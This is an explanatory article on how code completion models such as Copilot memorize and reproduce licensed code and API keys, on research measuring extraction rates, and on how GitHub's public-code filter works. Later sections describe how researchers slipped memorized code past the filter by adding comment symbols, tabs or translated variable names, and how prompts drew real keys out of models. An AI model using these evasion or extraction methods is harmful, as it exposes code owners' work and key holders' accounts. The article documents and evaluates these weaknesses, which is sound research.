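# Memorized code and secrets in code completion models, and GitHub Copilot's public-code filter

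## How Copilot comes to repeat existing code, and GitHub's count of how often

GitHub Copilot is an AI coding assistant from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share source code. GitHub released a preview of it in June 2021. As a programmer types, Copilot suggests the rest of the line or a whole function, which the programmer can accept, edit or ignore. The suggestions first came from a version of Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained on public code from GitHub and described in *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021). OpenAI's coding agent of the same name, launched in May 2025, is a separate product. Copilot has since run on many other models, so any figure for its behaviour applies only to one model at one date.

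Copilot sometimes suggests code that already exists, word for word, in a public repository, the shared folder where a project keeps its files and their history. The model generates this code by predicting one small piece of text at a time, as it does all its output, rather than by looking it up.

### Next-token prediction and memorization

Given a stretch of code, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction at each position in a real file with the token that stands there, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) so that this token becomes more probable. To produce a suggestion, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage x₁ … xₙ after a context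 c is therefore a product:

p(x₁ … xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The probability that a model outputs a given passage exactly is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which is tiny for most long passages. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 60-token passage comes out intact about once in 550 attempts. At 0.99 per token, it comes out intact more than half the time. Memorization means that the model has stored a specific training sequence and so gives it an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorized sequence. A near-verbatim copy differs from the training text only in small details, such as a renamed variable or a changed comment.

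Repetition in the training data leads to memorization because each copy of a passage pushes the weights in the same direction. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced Codex, describes a training set collected in May 2020 from Python files in 54 million public repositories. It contained 179 GB of unique files before filtering and 159 GB after. Unique files can still share passages. A licence header or a popular function may recur in thousands of otherwise different files, because programmers copy from one another, from course materials and from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. In August 2023 GitHub cited research on Java projects which found that up to 11% of repositories may contain code resembling Stack Overflow answers, mostly without attribution.

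GitHub and OpenAI have both used the mechanism to play down copying. In a 2024 FAQ, GitHub wrote that the models "do not contain any code", and Chen and colleagues attributed identical output to "predictive weightings in the model rather than retention and copying of specific code". The models have no stored library of files, but the contrast between weightings and retention is mistaken. In *SoK*, a 2023 survey of research on memorization, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues point out that any information a model has about its training data must be stored in its weights, and a weighting that reproduces a long passage is one way of retaining it. They add that extraction underestimates memorization because researchers can detect only what known methods bring out.

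### Licences and secrets in the training data

Much public code is released under an open-source licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code if they follow the licence's terms. Permissive licences such as the MIT licence require little more than that copies include the author's copyright notice and the licence text. The GNU General Public License (GPL) also requires anyone who distributes a program built on the code to offer that program's source under the GPL. A bare completion includes no notice and no sign that an original exists, so a programmer who accepts a long copied passage can breach its licence without knowing it. Much of the early argument about Copilot was about the GPL. A reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN (2021) called that focus misguided, and was right, because permissive licences require attribution too.

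Giving credit can be difficult even for a programmer who wants to do it. GitHub found that matching code frequently appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories, often under several licences, which sometimes conflict. A list of those repositories does not by itself identify the author.

Public repositories also contain secrets such as passwords, access tokens, and API keys, which identify a customer to an online service. They usually get there by accident. A programmer may paste a key into a script to test it, then save the script to a repository and forget about the key, or delete the key from the current version but leave it in the project's history. In *CodexLeaks*, Niu, Mirza and colleagues examined the risk that Codex would reproduce private or secret data. According to Salva's *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, GitHub's software truncates responses that contain hard-coded credentials.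 A realistic-looking credential in a suggestion doesn't prove a leak, though, because models also invent plausible details. The December 2022 version of GitHub's Copilot product page, *Your AI pair programmer*, gives the example of an engineer who typed "My name is Mona and my birthdate is" and received a fictitious date.

### Ziegler's study of 453,780 suggestions

GitHub made the first count of how often Copilot repeats its training data in ordinary use. Nearly 300 employees used Copilot in their daily work during its early development, and Albert Ziegler, a machine learning engineer at the company, went through the suggestions they had received. GitHub (2021) published the result on 30 June.

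Ziegler limited *Research recitation* to Python suggestions made up to 7 May 2021. This left 453,780 suggestions over 396 "user weeks", calendar weeks in which one person actively used Copilot on Python code. An automatic filter then looked for sequences of "words" that occurred in the same order in the training data. It counted each bracket, punctuation mark or other special character as a word and ignored spaces, tabs and line breaks. The filter kept a suggestion if the overlap was at least 60 words long. An average non-empty line of code has about 10 words, so the threshold corresponds to roughly six lines, although one dense line can pass it alone. For example, a single pattern for matching rows of numbers came to 100 words. If the overlap extended into code the user had already typed, that code counted towards the length, so a short completion of a well-known snippet could qualify.

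The filter discarded more than 99% of the suggestions and left 473, which Ziegler sorted by hand with help from other developers. Of these, 288 repeated another one, as might happen when a programmer typed a comment line and got almost the same suggestion again. Ziegler excluded 144 of the remaining 185 as too repetitive or too standard to count as quotation. These included long runs of the same HTML tag, lists such as the prime numbers or the Greek alphabet, and solutions that nearly everyone codes the same way, such as using the BeautifulSoup package to read a list from a Wikipedia page.

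The last 41 overlapped with something specific in existing code or comments, and Ziegler called only these "recitation". One came almost directly from robotics class coursework that students had uploaded in different variations.

GitHub counted 41 recitations in 396 user weeks, or about one every 10 user weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13 weeks. At that rate, a company with 100 Python programmers would see about ten a week. The interval comes from a Poisson test, which assumes that events occur independently at a steady rate. Ziegler expected the cases the filter found to come in bursts, and if recitations do too, the interval should be wider.

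Distinguishing a quotation from a standard way of doing things takes judgement. The labellers flagged uncertainty in only 34 cases, but Ziegler acknowledged that readers might reject the whole scheme, and GitHub released a dataset so they could classify the matches themselves. The dataset gives the matching text, the number of times it appeared in the training data and a link to an example. It omits the rest of the suggestion and the user's own code to protect privacy.

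### What the recited code had in common

All 41 snippets appeared in at least 10 different files, and 35 appeared in more than 100. In the most extreme case, Copilot suggested starting an empty file with the text of the GPL, which had appeared more than 700,000 times in the training data. Ziegler's explanation was that training went through each file only once, so a passage had to appear in many files for the model to memorize it.

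This is good evidence that recited code tends to be common code. It does not measure the chance that Copilot will recite a snippet found in, say, 100 files, because Ziegler started from the suggestions and did not count the common snippets that Copilot never suggested. Copilot may also sometimes recite rare code, since zero cases out of 41 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with up to about 7% of recitations coming from snippets in fewer than 10 files.

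The other pattern was that recitations clustered in empty or nearly empty files. At the top of a new file the prompt is generic, so the most probable continuation is whatever usually follows such an opening. A few hundred lines later, the file no longer closely matches any single training text. Small standalone scripts can stay generic for longer, as the robotics exercise did. By the time Ziegler's study appeared, GitHub had changed Copilot to require a minimum amount of file content before making a suggestion, so the version then available would not have shown some of the flagged suggestions. Outside researchers later tested both effects with controlled prompts. *Quantifying memorization across neural language models* cites Ziegler's study as one source of the hypotheses behind its experiments on context length.

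### Competing rates

The study yields several percentages, depending on what goes into the numerator.

| What counts | Number | Share of 453,780 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| All hits, repeats included | 473 | 0.104%, or 1 in 959 |
| Hits without repeats | 185 | 0.041%, or 1 in 2,453 |
| Recitations with repeats (inferred) | about 80 | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,700 |
| Recitations without repeats | 41 | 0.009%, or 1 in 11,068 |

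Chen and colleagues cited the study for the claim that output was identical to training data in less than 0.1% of cases. The study's only figure near 0.1% is the rate for all hits, which is slightly higher. They also wrote that the matching code consisted of common expressions and conventions that recurred throughout the training data. That describes the 144 suggestions Ziegler set aside, but not the robotics coursework.

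The row of about 80 is inferred from Ziegler's estimate that roughly 17% of the filter's finds would be recitations, with a 95% interval of 14% to 21%. Ziegler does not state the base for that percentage. The 17% matches neither 41 out of 185, which is 22%, nor 41 out of 473, which is 9%. It fits if the base is all 473 hits and repeats of a recitation also count as recitations, which gives about 80. The width of the interval supports this reading, since a sample of 185 would have produced a wider one. So does the remark that the 34 uncertain labels were fewer than 10% of cases, because 34 is 7% of 473 but 18% of 185.

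The lowest rate in the table divides 41 recitations, a count that excludes repeats, by 453,780 suggestions, a count that includes them. With repeats included in both, about 80 of the suggestions on the screen contained a recitation, or 0.018%, which is double the rate in the table. The figure of one per 10 user weeks measures how often a programmer met a new recitation.

GitHub's later public figure is much higher than any of these. In December 2022 GitHub wrote, citing its "latest internal research", that about 1% of the time a suggestion may contain a snippet longer than about 150 characters that matches the training set. By August 2023 it described these as matches with public code and put the rate at "less than one percent". Salva also gives about 1% for matches with public code, and says they cluster where Copilot lacks context. A match can be boilerplate, so the nearest equivalent in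 Ziegler's study is the 473 hits, not the 41 recitations.

Even then the later figure is about ten times as high. The employees received about 1,146 suggestions per user week, so a 1% rate would mean 11 matches a week, while Ziegler's filter found slightly more than one. A looser length threshold is unlikely to be the reason, because GitHub equates 150 characters with about 65 lexemes, the small units into which software divides code, and Ziegler required 60 words of much the same kind. The difference could come from other programming languages, less experienced users, a changed model or a larger body of code to match against. GitHub has not published the research behind the 1%, so there is no way to choose among these explanations.

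### Limits of the count, and later models

Ziegler's study is still the more informative source, because it explains its method. It covers only one language and one group, developers at GitHub and Microsoft who were trying out an unreleased product. Ziegler noted that results might differ for people with other coding habits, and that some of the employees wrote Python only part of the time, which lowers the number of recitations per user week. Professionals also spend most of their day deep in existing files, where recitation is rare, so students and hobbyists, who start new scripts more often, probably see more of it.

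The filter misses some copies. If a match has to be an unbroken run of words, as the description suggests, then changing one variable name in the middle of a copied 100-word function leaves two runs of about 50 words, both below the threshold. Ziegler acknowledged the problem and gave the example of an altered version of the Zen of Python, a well-known list of maxims about the language, which the tool would find hard to detect although its source was obvious. The study also could not have detected a leaked API key that appeared alone, because a key is at most a few words long, so its low rates don't measure how often Copilot leaks credentials.

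GitHub was also measuring its own product, with training data that outsiders could not search. Ziegler did report the unwelcome result that Copilot recites existing code, and recommended that Copilot tell users when a suggestion matches such code. The public-code filter grew out of that proposal. Outsiders can use the released dataset to check how Ziegler sorted the hits, but not what the study's filter removed.

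GitHub does not appear to have published a comparable count for any later model. GitHub's *The road to better completions* presents a custom completion model and reports gains in the number of characters that programmers accept and keep. GitHub's current documentation repeats the "less than one percent" figure without naming a study, model or date. GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions lists "protected material" among its safety evaluations and describes tests for intellectual property risks whenever the base model changes. It calls the probability of a match with the training set low but gives no number.

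## What researchers have extracted from code models: licensed code and secrets

Unlike GitHub's staff, outside researchers cannot search the data used to train Copilot's models. Most have instead tried to extract training data from open models, which anyone can download and which are often released with that data.

### The prefix-suffix test

The standard experiment splits a passage of training data into a prefix and a suffix. The researcher gives the model the prefix and checks whether it produces the suffix. The probability of an exact match is the product of the suffix's token probabilities, given the prefix.

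If the suffix has 50 tokens with an average probability of 0.99 (strictly the geometric mean, because the probabilities multiply), the model outputs the whole suffix with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If the average is 0.95, the probability falls to about 0.08. A single attempt would then usually fail, but 38 attempts would give a 95% chance of seeing the suffix at least once.

Many studies make one attempt with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. The result is repeatable, but it does not show how often a product that samples its output would produce the suffix. If each token in a 50-token suffix has a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding produces the suffix every time, while random sampling would produce it about once in 120 billion attempts. If a wrong token is slightly more probable than the right one at a single position,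 greedy decoding misses the suffix, even though sampling might produce it nearly half the time.

### Verbatim code from early open models

Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, ran the test on 17 models, most of them built for code. To find passages that a model was likely to have memorized, they took 150-token spans from Python files with at least five duplicates on GitHub. They gave the first 100 tokens of each span to CodeGen-2B-Mono, a Python model from Salesforce, and kept 1,000 spans whose last 50 tokens it reproduced. They then tested every model on these spans, giving it only the 50 tokens directly before the last 50.

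With the shorter prefix, CodeGen-2B-Mono recovered only 30% of the suffixes it had just produced. Longer prefixes help in this test because every token comes from the training file. In ordinary use, the extra context is mostly the programmer's own code, so the result is compatible with GitHub's finding that recitations cluster in nearly empty files.

Larger models recovered more. The rate rose from 10% for the CodeGen-Mono model with 350 million parameters (weights) to 38% at about 7 billion and 47% at 16 billion. The 47% is a share of passages that a sibling model had already reproduced, so it doesn't measure how much of all its training data the model can reproduce.

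How much the models reproduced also depended on the kind of content. The largest model reproduced 69% of the passages made up of dictionaries and similar tables of data, and 44% of those with ordinary program logic. For the smallest model, the figures were 38% and 6%. A model can often predict the next line of a loop from the rules of the language, but it can complete arbitrary values, such as a list of data or an API key, only if it has stored them.

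Al-Kaswan and colleagues also concluded that code models memorize less than models of ordinary language. Pythia-6.9B, a general text model, recovered 73% of the passages in a similar English-language benchmark, nearly twice the rate of the CodeGen-Mono model of about the same size. The comparison is weak because each English prefix had only one continuation in the training data, while a code prefix could have several. If a model reproduced a continuation other than the one the benchmark expected, it was marked as a failure.

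Their evidence on further training is more useful. Salesforce trained CodeGen in stages and released a model after each one. The first stage used the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text with some code.

| Training of CodeGen-2B | Python suffixes recovered | Pile suffixes recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile only | 7.7% | 57.5% |
| Then several programming languages | 20.4% | 31.0% |
| Then Python only | 30.3% | 20.2% |

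The Python column is biased in favour of the last model because that model helped select the passages. The Pile column has no such bias, and a fifth of its passages were still recoverable after two further rounds of training on code. So a company that fine-tunes an existing model on its own code also inherits some of what the original model memorized.

In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) prompted CodeParrot, a Python model with 1.5 billion parameters, with only the special token that marks the start of a text, and generated 20,000 outputs of 512 tokens each. They searched the training data for exact copies and found 40,125 different memorized snippets, about two per output. Of 381 snippets that they read, 277 contained documentation, such as licence notices, and 239 contained program logic. The share of documentation is high partly because a model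 with no prompt tends to write the top of a file, where licence notices usually appear. CodeParrot also reproduced a function from a project under the Apache License, which requires attribution.

Snippets that occurred more often in the training data also occurred more often in the output, as GitHub's study had suggested. Yang and colleagues then ranked outputs from two models already in practical use, InCoder and StarCoder, by a statistical sign of memorization. Among the 100 top-ranked outputs from each model, 81 of InCoder's and 75 of StarCoder's contained code that they could find on GitHub. These figures cover only the top-ranked outputs, so they are not rates for everything the models write.

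### Copied function in different text

All of these tests look for copied text, so they would miss a model that reproduced what a function does but changed the variable names and structure. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this kind of memorization in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*.

The difficulty is that similar behaviour is weak evidence of copying. Two programmers who solve the same problem often write functions that do the same thing, and a capable model may simply solve it too. Meeus and colleagues therefore compared two versions of each model. The target version had trained on the data in question. The reference version, usually a copy saved earlier in training, had not yet been through that stage. They counted a function as functionally memorized if it met three conditions:

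- The target's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of test inputs.
- Its text differed from the original, with a score below 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of how many short runs of tokens two texts share.
- The reference version's attempt did not reach the 80% mark.

The researchers tested the 32-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-3, StarCoder and CrystalCoder on code in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go. To exclude textbook exercises and boilerplate, they had a language model pick functions whose logic seemed specific to a real product or organisation, such as a pricing rule. Between 7% and 10% of sampled functions qualified, and the tests used up to 5,000 from each dataset. The prompt contained the function's signature (the line that gives its name and inputs) and up to 250 tokens of context from the original file, but no description of what the function should do.

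Comparing behaviour required running the code, but a function cut out of a larger program may need a database, a network connection or other parts of that program to run. For each function, a coding agent, Claude Code, built stand-ins for whatever was missing and designed ten inputs. It then ran the original and both generated versions, and compared their return values, errors, written files and other effects. This gave a usable result for about 90% of functions in most languages and 80% in Rust.

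In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo-3-32B wrote a function with the same values but a different structure. It matched the original on 80% of inputs, although its BLEU score was 0.26. The reference version used made-up logic instead and matched the original on none of the inputs.

Across all models and languages, 0.3% to 3.4% of the selected functions were functionally memorized, and 0.3% to 1.0% were copied nearly verbatim under the same comparison. Functional memorization rates were 1.0% to 3.4% for OLMo-3-32B, highest in C and Rust, and 0.7% to 2.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The older StarCoder and CrystalCoder stayed at 0.3% to 0.5%, perhaps because they write fewer working functions.

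Textual and functional copying overlap little. For OLMo-3-32B, a text comparison missed 92% of the functions that the behavioural test had flagged. Of the functions with closely matching text, 67% did not behave like the original, often because they shared boilerplate or comments but not the logic. An audit that uses only one of these tests will therefore miss many copies.

Some of the 0.3% to 3.4% may not be copying. Each model trained on much other data between its reference and target versions, so it may have got some functions right because it had improved at programming in general, as Meeus and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that the Python functions OLMo-3-32B reproduced in behaviour but not in text had on average 83 near-duplicates in meaning elsewhere in the training data, against 14 for functions it did not reproduce. Logic that appears in dozens of variants may be a common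 pattern rather than one owner's invention, even if a language model judged it proprietary. The study is therefore stronger evidence that text comparison misses reproduced logic than that models often reveal a particular company's logic.

Checking behaviour is also slow, at two to five minutes per function. The best faster substitute was a language model that judged whether two functions were equivalent. It caught 68% of true matches and wrongly flagged 1% of the other functions. True matches made up about 2% of the functions in that trial, so at those rates roughly four in ten flagged functions would be false alarms.

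Verbatim copying persists in newer models. Meeus and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a programming test built from real bug fixes, after finding that frontier models could reproduce the reference fixes word for word or nearly so.

### API keys and passwords

A model that has seen many keys learns their format and can make up new ones that fit it, so a well-formed key may be fictitious. A Google API key, for example, has a fixed four-character opening followed by 35 letters, digits and symbols. If a generated key matches one in public code, that is much stronger evidence that the model memorized it. There are about 10⁶³ possible Google keys, so a coincidental match is practically impossible. Even then, the owner may have revoked the key, or it may be a sample from a company's documentation.

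Three teams have used different methods to look for secrets. Niu and colleagues sent 512 prompts designed to draw out personal data and secrets to the original Codex, using OpenAI's programming interface rather than Copilot. In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023), Huang, Li and colleagues tested Copilot and Amazon's CodeWhisperer in July 2023. They removed the keys from public files and asked the assistants to fill the gaps. In *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024), Nie, Xu and colleagues tested five open models on 1,200 files, prompting them with the few lines before each key and the key's fixed opening characters.

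| Study | Outputs | Well-formed | Found in public code | Still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues, prompts for secrets only | 625 | no count | 4 | not tried |
| Huang and colleagues, Copilot / CodeWhisperer | 8,127 / 736 | 2,702 / 129 | 200 / 18 | 2 in all |
| Nie and colleagues, five models together | 6,000 | 2,684 | 1,076, including keys that worked | no separate count |

Niu and colleagues found 43 leaks among 2,560 outputs, or 1.7%. They calculated their more prominent figure of 8% by dividing the same 43 leaks by the number of prompts, each of which produced five outputs. Most of the leaks were personal details such as email addresses and dates of birth. Their table also includes two passwords or tokens, a private key and an item of biometric data. In 30 of the 43 cases, the information belonged to someone other than the person in the prompt, often a person listed nearby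 in the same file.

The Copilot result is the most direct evidence about a product in use. About a third of the suggestions contained a well-formed key, but only 7% of those keys turned up on GitHub. Huang and colleagues tried only three types of key, all for sandboxes, where programmers test a service without real customers or money. The two keys that worked were samples from the documentation of Stripe, a payments company. The study showed that Copilot could reproduce keys from public code, but did not obtain a working key to anyone's live account.

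Nie and colleagues counted a key as real if it still worked, or if they found it on GitHub and it was not an obvious usage example. Their total of 1,076 adds up the results for five models, so a key that two models produced may count twice. The largest group was Stripe test keys. Three of the six types they targeted identify an account or application and give access only together with a separate secret value. Results were much poorer for eight other types of credential. In 4,000 attempts, the five models produced 1,139 well-formed strings, of which 81 were real. None of the 101 well-formed GitHub access tokens they produced was real.

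Nie and colleagues compared the token probabilities of 311 real and 311 invented keys generated by StarCoder2-15B. In real keys, the first few tokens had low probabilities because many keys start in similar ways. Once those tokens matched only one memorized key, the probabilities rose and stayed high. By the tenth step, token probabilities were above 0.9 for all 100 real Google keys, while those for invented keys ranged from 0 to 0.9. Real keys also had a wider gap in probability between the chosen token and the next most likely one, and invented keys were more often repetitive.

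A method that used these signs to guide the models' output, and excluded characters that the key's format does not allow, recovered 1,076 real keys. An ordinary search that kept the five most probable continuations at each step recovered 845, so most of the keys could be extracted without the new technique. The signs do not prove whether a particular key is real or invented. A key that its owner had revoked and deleted from GitHub would have been counted as "invented", and widely copied documentation samples have the same high probabilities as real keys.

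### Attack rates and ordinary use

The researchers chose passages that models were likely to have memorized, or files that contained keys, and then supplied the surrounding text. Programmers rarely type the exact lines that precede someone else's password, so these percentages are not rates per suggestion in ordinary use, unlike the rate from GitHub's count of 41 recitations. In tests by Niu and colleagues, the output looked like a leak about once in 1,000 attempts when a prompt merely opened a password field. The rate rose to 26% with more specific prompts, which added a name or the first characters of a password.

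The attack rates show that the models contain this material and that someone looking for it can extract some of it. They probably understate how much the models contain, because each study tried a limited set of prompts and could confirm a secret only if it was still public or still worked. An attacker can also search GitHub directly for secrets that remain public, although that is not always easier. When Niu and colleagues searched GitHub for the prompts behind their 43 leaks and read the top results, only nine searches led to personal information.

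Only Huang's team tested Copilot, and GitHub has changed its models many times since July 2023. The larger models in these experiments usually memorized more than smaller ones of the same family, but researchers can't use that trend to calculate a current commercial model's memorization rate, because its training data, filters and later training also differ.

### Deduplication and secret scanning of training data

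If repetition drives memorization, removing duplicates before training should reduce it. The link between repetition and memorization is well supported. In the OLMo-3 experiments, Python functions that the model reproduced nearly word for word averaged 4.8 near-duplicates in the training data, compared with 0.2 for functions it did not reproduce. Evidence that removing duplicates works is more mixed. Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared Pythia-6.9B with a version trained on deduplicated data and recovered almost the same share of English passages from each, 72.8% and 71.8%. However, Pythia's developers had removed only whole duplicate files, so passages shared between different files remained. They had also trained the deduplicated version for one and a half passes over its smaller dataset, which reintroduced some repetition. The result is therefore evidence against this form of deduplication,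 but doesn't show that removing repeated passages would fail.

Removing textual duplicates would probably do little about functional memorization, which was associated with duplicates in meaning. Meeus and colleagues recommend removing those too, but they did not test the benefit by training a model on such data. They tried to suppress memorized functions after training, but every method reduced the model's general ability. In *CodeIPPrompt*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2023) explored fine-tuning and filtering tokens during generation as remedies for licence violations, and concluded that better methods were needed.

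Nie and colleagues recommend scanning the training data for secrets and deleting them, but they did not test this. It should work well for keys with a fixed format, since the team used simple text patterns to find more than 25,000 public files with such keys. Passwords have no fixed format, so a scanner will miss more of them. Niu and colleagues credit GitHub's secret scanning, which warns users about keys in their repositories, for the low share of secrets among the leaks they found (6 per 1,000 outputs, against 28 for identifying details such as email addresses). Their explanation is a guess, because they had no comparison from before the scanning began and used different prompts for the two categories. A warning also comes too late if someone has already copied the repository into a training set. Once a model has trained on a key, the owner's only reliable protection is to revoke it.

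## How Copilot's public-code filter works and what it misses

Cleaning the training data doesn't stop a model from memorizing code, so GitHub also uses a public-code filter, which compares Copilot's suggestions with public code on GitHub before a programmer sees them. Depending on the user's setting, Copilot either withholds a matching suggestion or shows it with links to the repositories where the same code appears. GitHub calls showing these links code referencing.

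### From the model to the editor

When a programmer types the first line of a function, Copilot builds a prompt from the surrounding code and related files and sends it through a proxy server to the model. The model's suggestions return through the same server, which, according to Salva, tests each one for toxic language, relevance, obvious bugs and common security flaws. A separate check cuts off responses that contain unique identifiers, such as email addresses, IP addresses and hard-coded credentials. Copilot can also compare suggestions with public code, and this is the only optional check.

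To check a suggestion against public code, GitHub removes whitespace, then searches an index of all public repositories on its site. It compares the suggestion together with its surrounding code, about 150 characters in all. A 60-character completion could therefore match if the programmer had already typed the 90 characters that precede it in a public file. Salva instead says the threshold applies to suggestions longer than about 150 characters, which would exempt that completion. If the user has chosen to block matches, Copilot discards a matching suggestion and moves on to the next one in the queue.

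In August 2023 GitHub said this search had 10 to 20 milliseconds to run. That rules out slow comparisons, such as running two functions to see whether they behave alike.

### Blocking and code referencing, 2022 to 2026

GitHub introduced blocking in June 2022. Later that year, the company wrote in *Preview* that blocking did not suit every use and promised an inventory of similar code that users could sort by licence or date. Its example was a line of JavaScript that starts an application built with React, a popular library. The line appears in thousands of files because it is the conventional way to start one. At 65 characters, it is too short to reach the filter's threshold by itself.

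Code referencing entered a private beta in August 2023. GitHub later made it generally available for completions and chat, at first only in the editor VS Code. Microsoft also offers the same search to developers of other AI tools through its Azure cloud service.

Copilot now logs references for inline suggestions, which appear as a programmer types. Each entry lists the matching files and any licences GitHub found for them. To check that the feature works, GitHub suggests typing the opening of FizzBuzz, a common beginner's exercise, and accepting the completion. One sample log lists two matching files, one with no identified licence and one under the GPL. Many people have written FizzBuzz, so neither file is necessarily the source of the suggestion.

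GitHub logs a reference only when the programmer accepts an inline suggestion, and it does not check suggestions that the programmer has altered. In 2023 GitHub said one benefit of references was that programmers could evaluate the context of matching code before accepting it, but a log entry written after acceptance comes too late for that. Copilot Chat does better because it shows a link to the matches with its response.

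The setting is weaker for Copilot's agents, which carry out whole tasks instead of completing a line. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) announced code references in February for what is now called the cloud agent, but this agent has no "Block" mode. GitHub therefore says blocking is available in "most" Copilot products and lists the exceptions in its application card for agents.

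| Product | If the user chooses "Block" | References to matching code |
|---|---|---|
| Inline suggestions | Copilot withholds matches | In a log, after the user accepts an unaltered suggestion |
| Chat | Copilot withholds matches | With the response |
| Cloud agent | Matches may still appear | In the session log |
| Command-line tool (CLI) | Matches may still appear | Not among the products GitHub lists |
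| Spark, an app builder | Matches may still appear | None |

Copilot shows references for inline suggestions and chat only if the user allows matches. A company that selects "Block" but has agents do most of its programming gets much less protection than the setting's name suggests.

### The filter and Microsoft's copyright indemnity

The setting also affects who pays for a legal defence. Microsoft and GitHub promise to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over Copilot's output. To qualify under Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, these customers can either set the filter to "Block" or allow matches with references and comply with the licences cited.

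The second option is newer. In June 2023, GitHub replaced a requirement to use "all filtering features" with a requirement to set this one filter to "Block", according to its *Updates to Customer Terms*. In July 2024, Microsoft's *GitHub Offerings* still contained a clause that made the defence depend on the filter. GitHub removed the requirement from its own Copilot terms that September and instead referred customers to Microsoft's list of mitigations. Microsoft had also dropped its clause by March 2026.

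New contract terms for all of GitHub's generative AI products took effect on 5 March 2026. GitHub says they include the commitments in the old Copilot terms. The old terms still apply to licences bought directly from GitHub before that date, according to GitHub's *Customer Terms*. Microsoft also changed its wider copyright commitment in August 2026. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, reports that customers using AI products with configurable instructions or safety systems must now follow Microsoft's published safeguards even if they keep the default settings. The new wording refers to "any Copilot" but doesn't name a newly covered product.

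GitHub extended the promise to code referencing only for the Business and Enterprise plans, and an older GitHub guide restricted it to unmodified suggestions. It is unclear how the condition applies to products that cannot block matches. A customer who selects "Block" meets the literal requirement, even if the cloud agent then outputs a match. It is safer to also comply with any licence in the agent's session log. Spark users cannot do this because Spark cites no licences.

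### Code that the filter cannot match

GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so the search can miss code published since the last refresh. It can also miss code from public repositories deleted before GitHub built the index, even if a model trained on that code while it was public. The index excludes private repositories and code outside GitHub, but Copilot's models have also trained on publicly available text and code from other sources. A function memorized from a programming blog will trigger the filter only if it is also in a public GitHub repository.

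The filter can also miss copies with small changes. If Copilot reproduces a 1,000-character function but changes every hundredth character, the longest unchanged run is 99 characters. A search for 150 identical characters then finds nothing, although 99% of the text is the same. Renaming a variable can also hide a copy from the filter, as it can from Ziegler's 60-word detector.

Secrets are usually too short for the filter to match on their own. A 20-character key matches only if about 130 characters of neighbouring code also match, which is rare in a different program. Leaked keys must therefore be caught mostly by the separate check on unique identifiers, and GitHub has not explained how that check recognizes a credential. Copilot still suggested well-formed keys to Huang and colleagues in July 2023, so at that time the check either did not exist or let them through.

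GitHub says the filter blocks "a match, or a near match", but does not define a near match. The only change it says it makes to the text before comparing it is removing whitespace. It does not disclose whether the filter also ignores capitalization, comments or variable names, how many differences it tolerates, or whether it counts the 150 characters before or after removing whitespace. Without these details, nobody outside GitHub can be sure whether the altered 1,000-character function would get through.

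### Tests of the 2022 filter

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues tested Copilot with blocking switched on, when it still ran on Codex, for *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (2022). They tried to obtain a famous function from the video game Quake that quickly approximates one divided by a square root. Copilot stopped before completing the function when they typed its original opening, but when they put the comment symbol "#" in front of the opening, it wrote out the whole function with "#" before every line. They also obtained the function by translating the variable names into French or Spanish, or by adding an underscore to them.

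The comment symbol adds only one character per line, but the function's lines are mostly about 30 characters long, so no run of 150 characters stays unchanged. If the filter did look for near matches in 2022, its tolerance was too small to catch this change.

These prompts are weak evidence about accidental copying, since someone who types half of the Quake function in French already knows what they are copying. The cases in which the researchers disguised nothing are more worrying. They gave Copilot passages that occur many times in the Pile, the text collection that CodeGen first trained on, and some continuations got past the filter because the model had made a spelling mistake or changed a capital letter. Others differed only in whitespace, which GitHub said the filter ignored. Ippolito and colleagues suspected that the model had replaced tabs with spaces, and they also evaded the filter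 by adding tabs to the Quake function.

The tests gave only examples, so they do not show how often this happens in ordinary work. GitHub released an updated filter in August 2023, which may handle some of these cases differently.

### A filter that blocks every exact copy

Because GitHub keeps its algorithm secret, Ippolito and colleagues built a stricter filter of their own, called MemFree, to see what an exact-match filter could achieve at best. Copilot checks a suggestion after the model has written it. MemFree checks every token as the model chooses it:

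1. The model proposes its next token.
2. The program joins this token to the previous nine and looks up the resulting run of ten in a list of runs from the training data.
3. If the run is on the list, the program sets the token's probability to zero and the model takes its next choice.

When a filter rejects whole suggestions, a model that assigns very high probability to a memorized passage may generate it again at every attempt, and the user gets nothing. MemFree also solves this problem, because the model has to depart from the memorized text but can still finish its answer.

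Looking up every run in hundreds of gigabytes of text would normally be slow, so the researchers used a Bloom filter, a compact way to record which items belong to a set. The filter starts as a long row of zeros. To add a run of tokens, the program calculates seven positions from the run and writes a 1 at each. To look up a run, the program checks whether all seven of its positions hold a 1. A run that the program has added always passes, but one that it hasn't added occasionally passes too, because other entries have filled the same positions.

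For N runs and a false-alarm rate f, the row needs m bits:

m = −N × ln(f) / (ln 2)²

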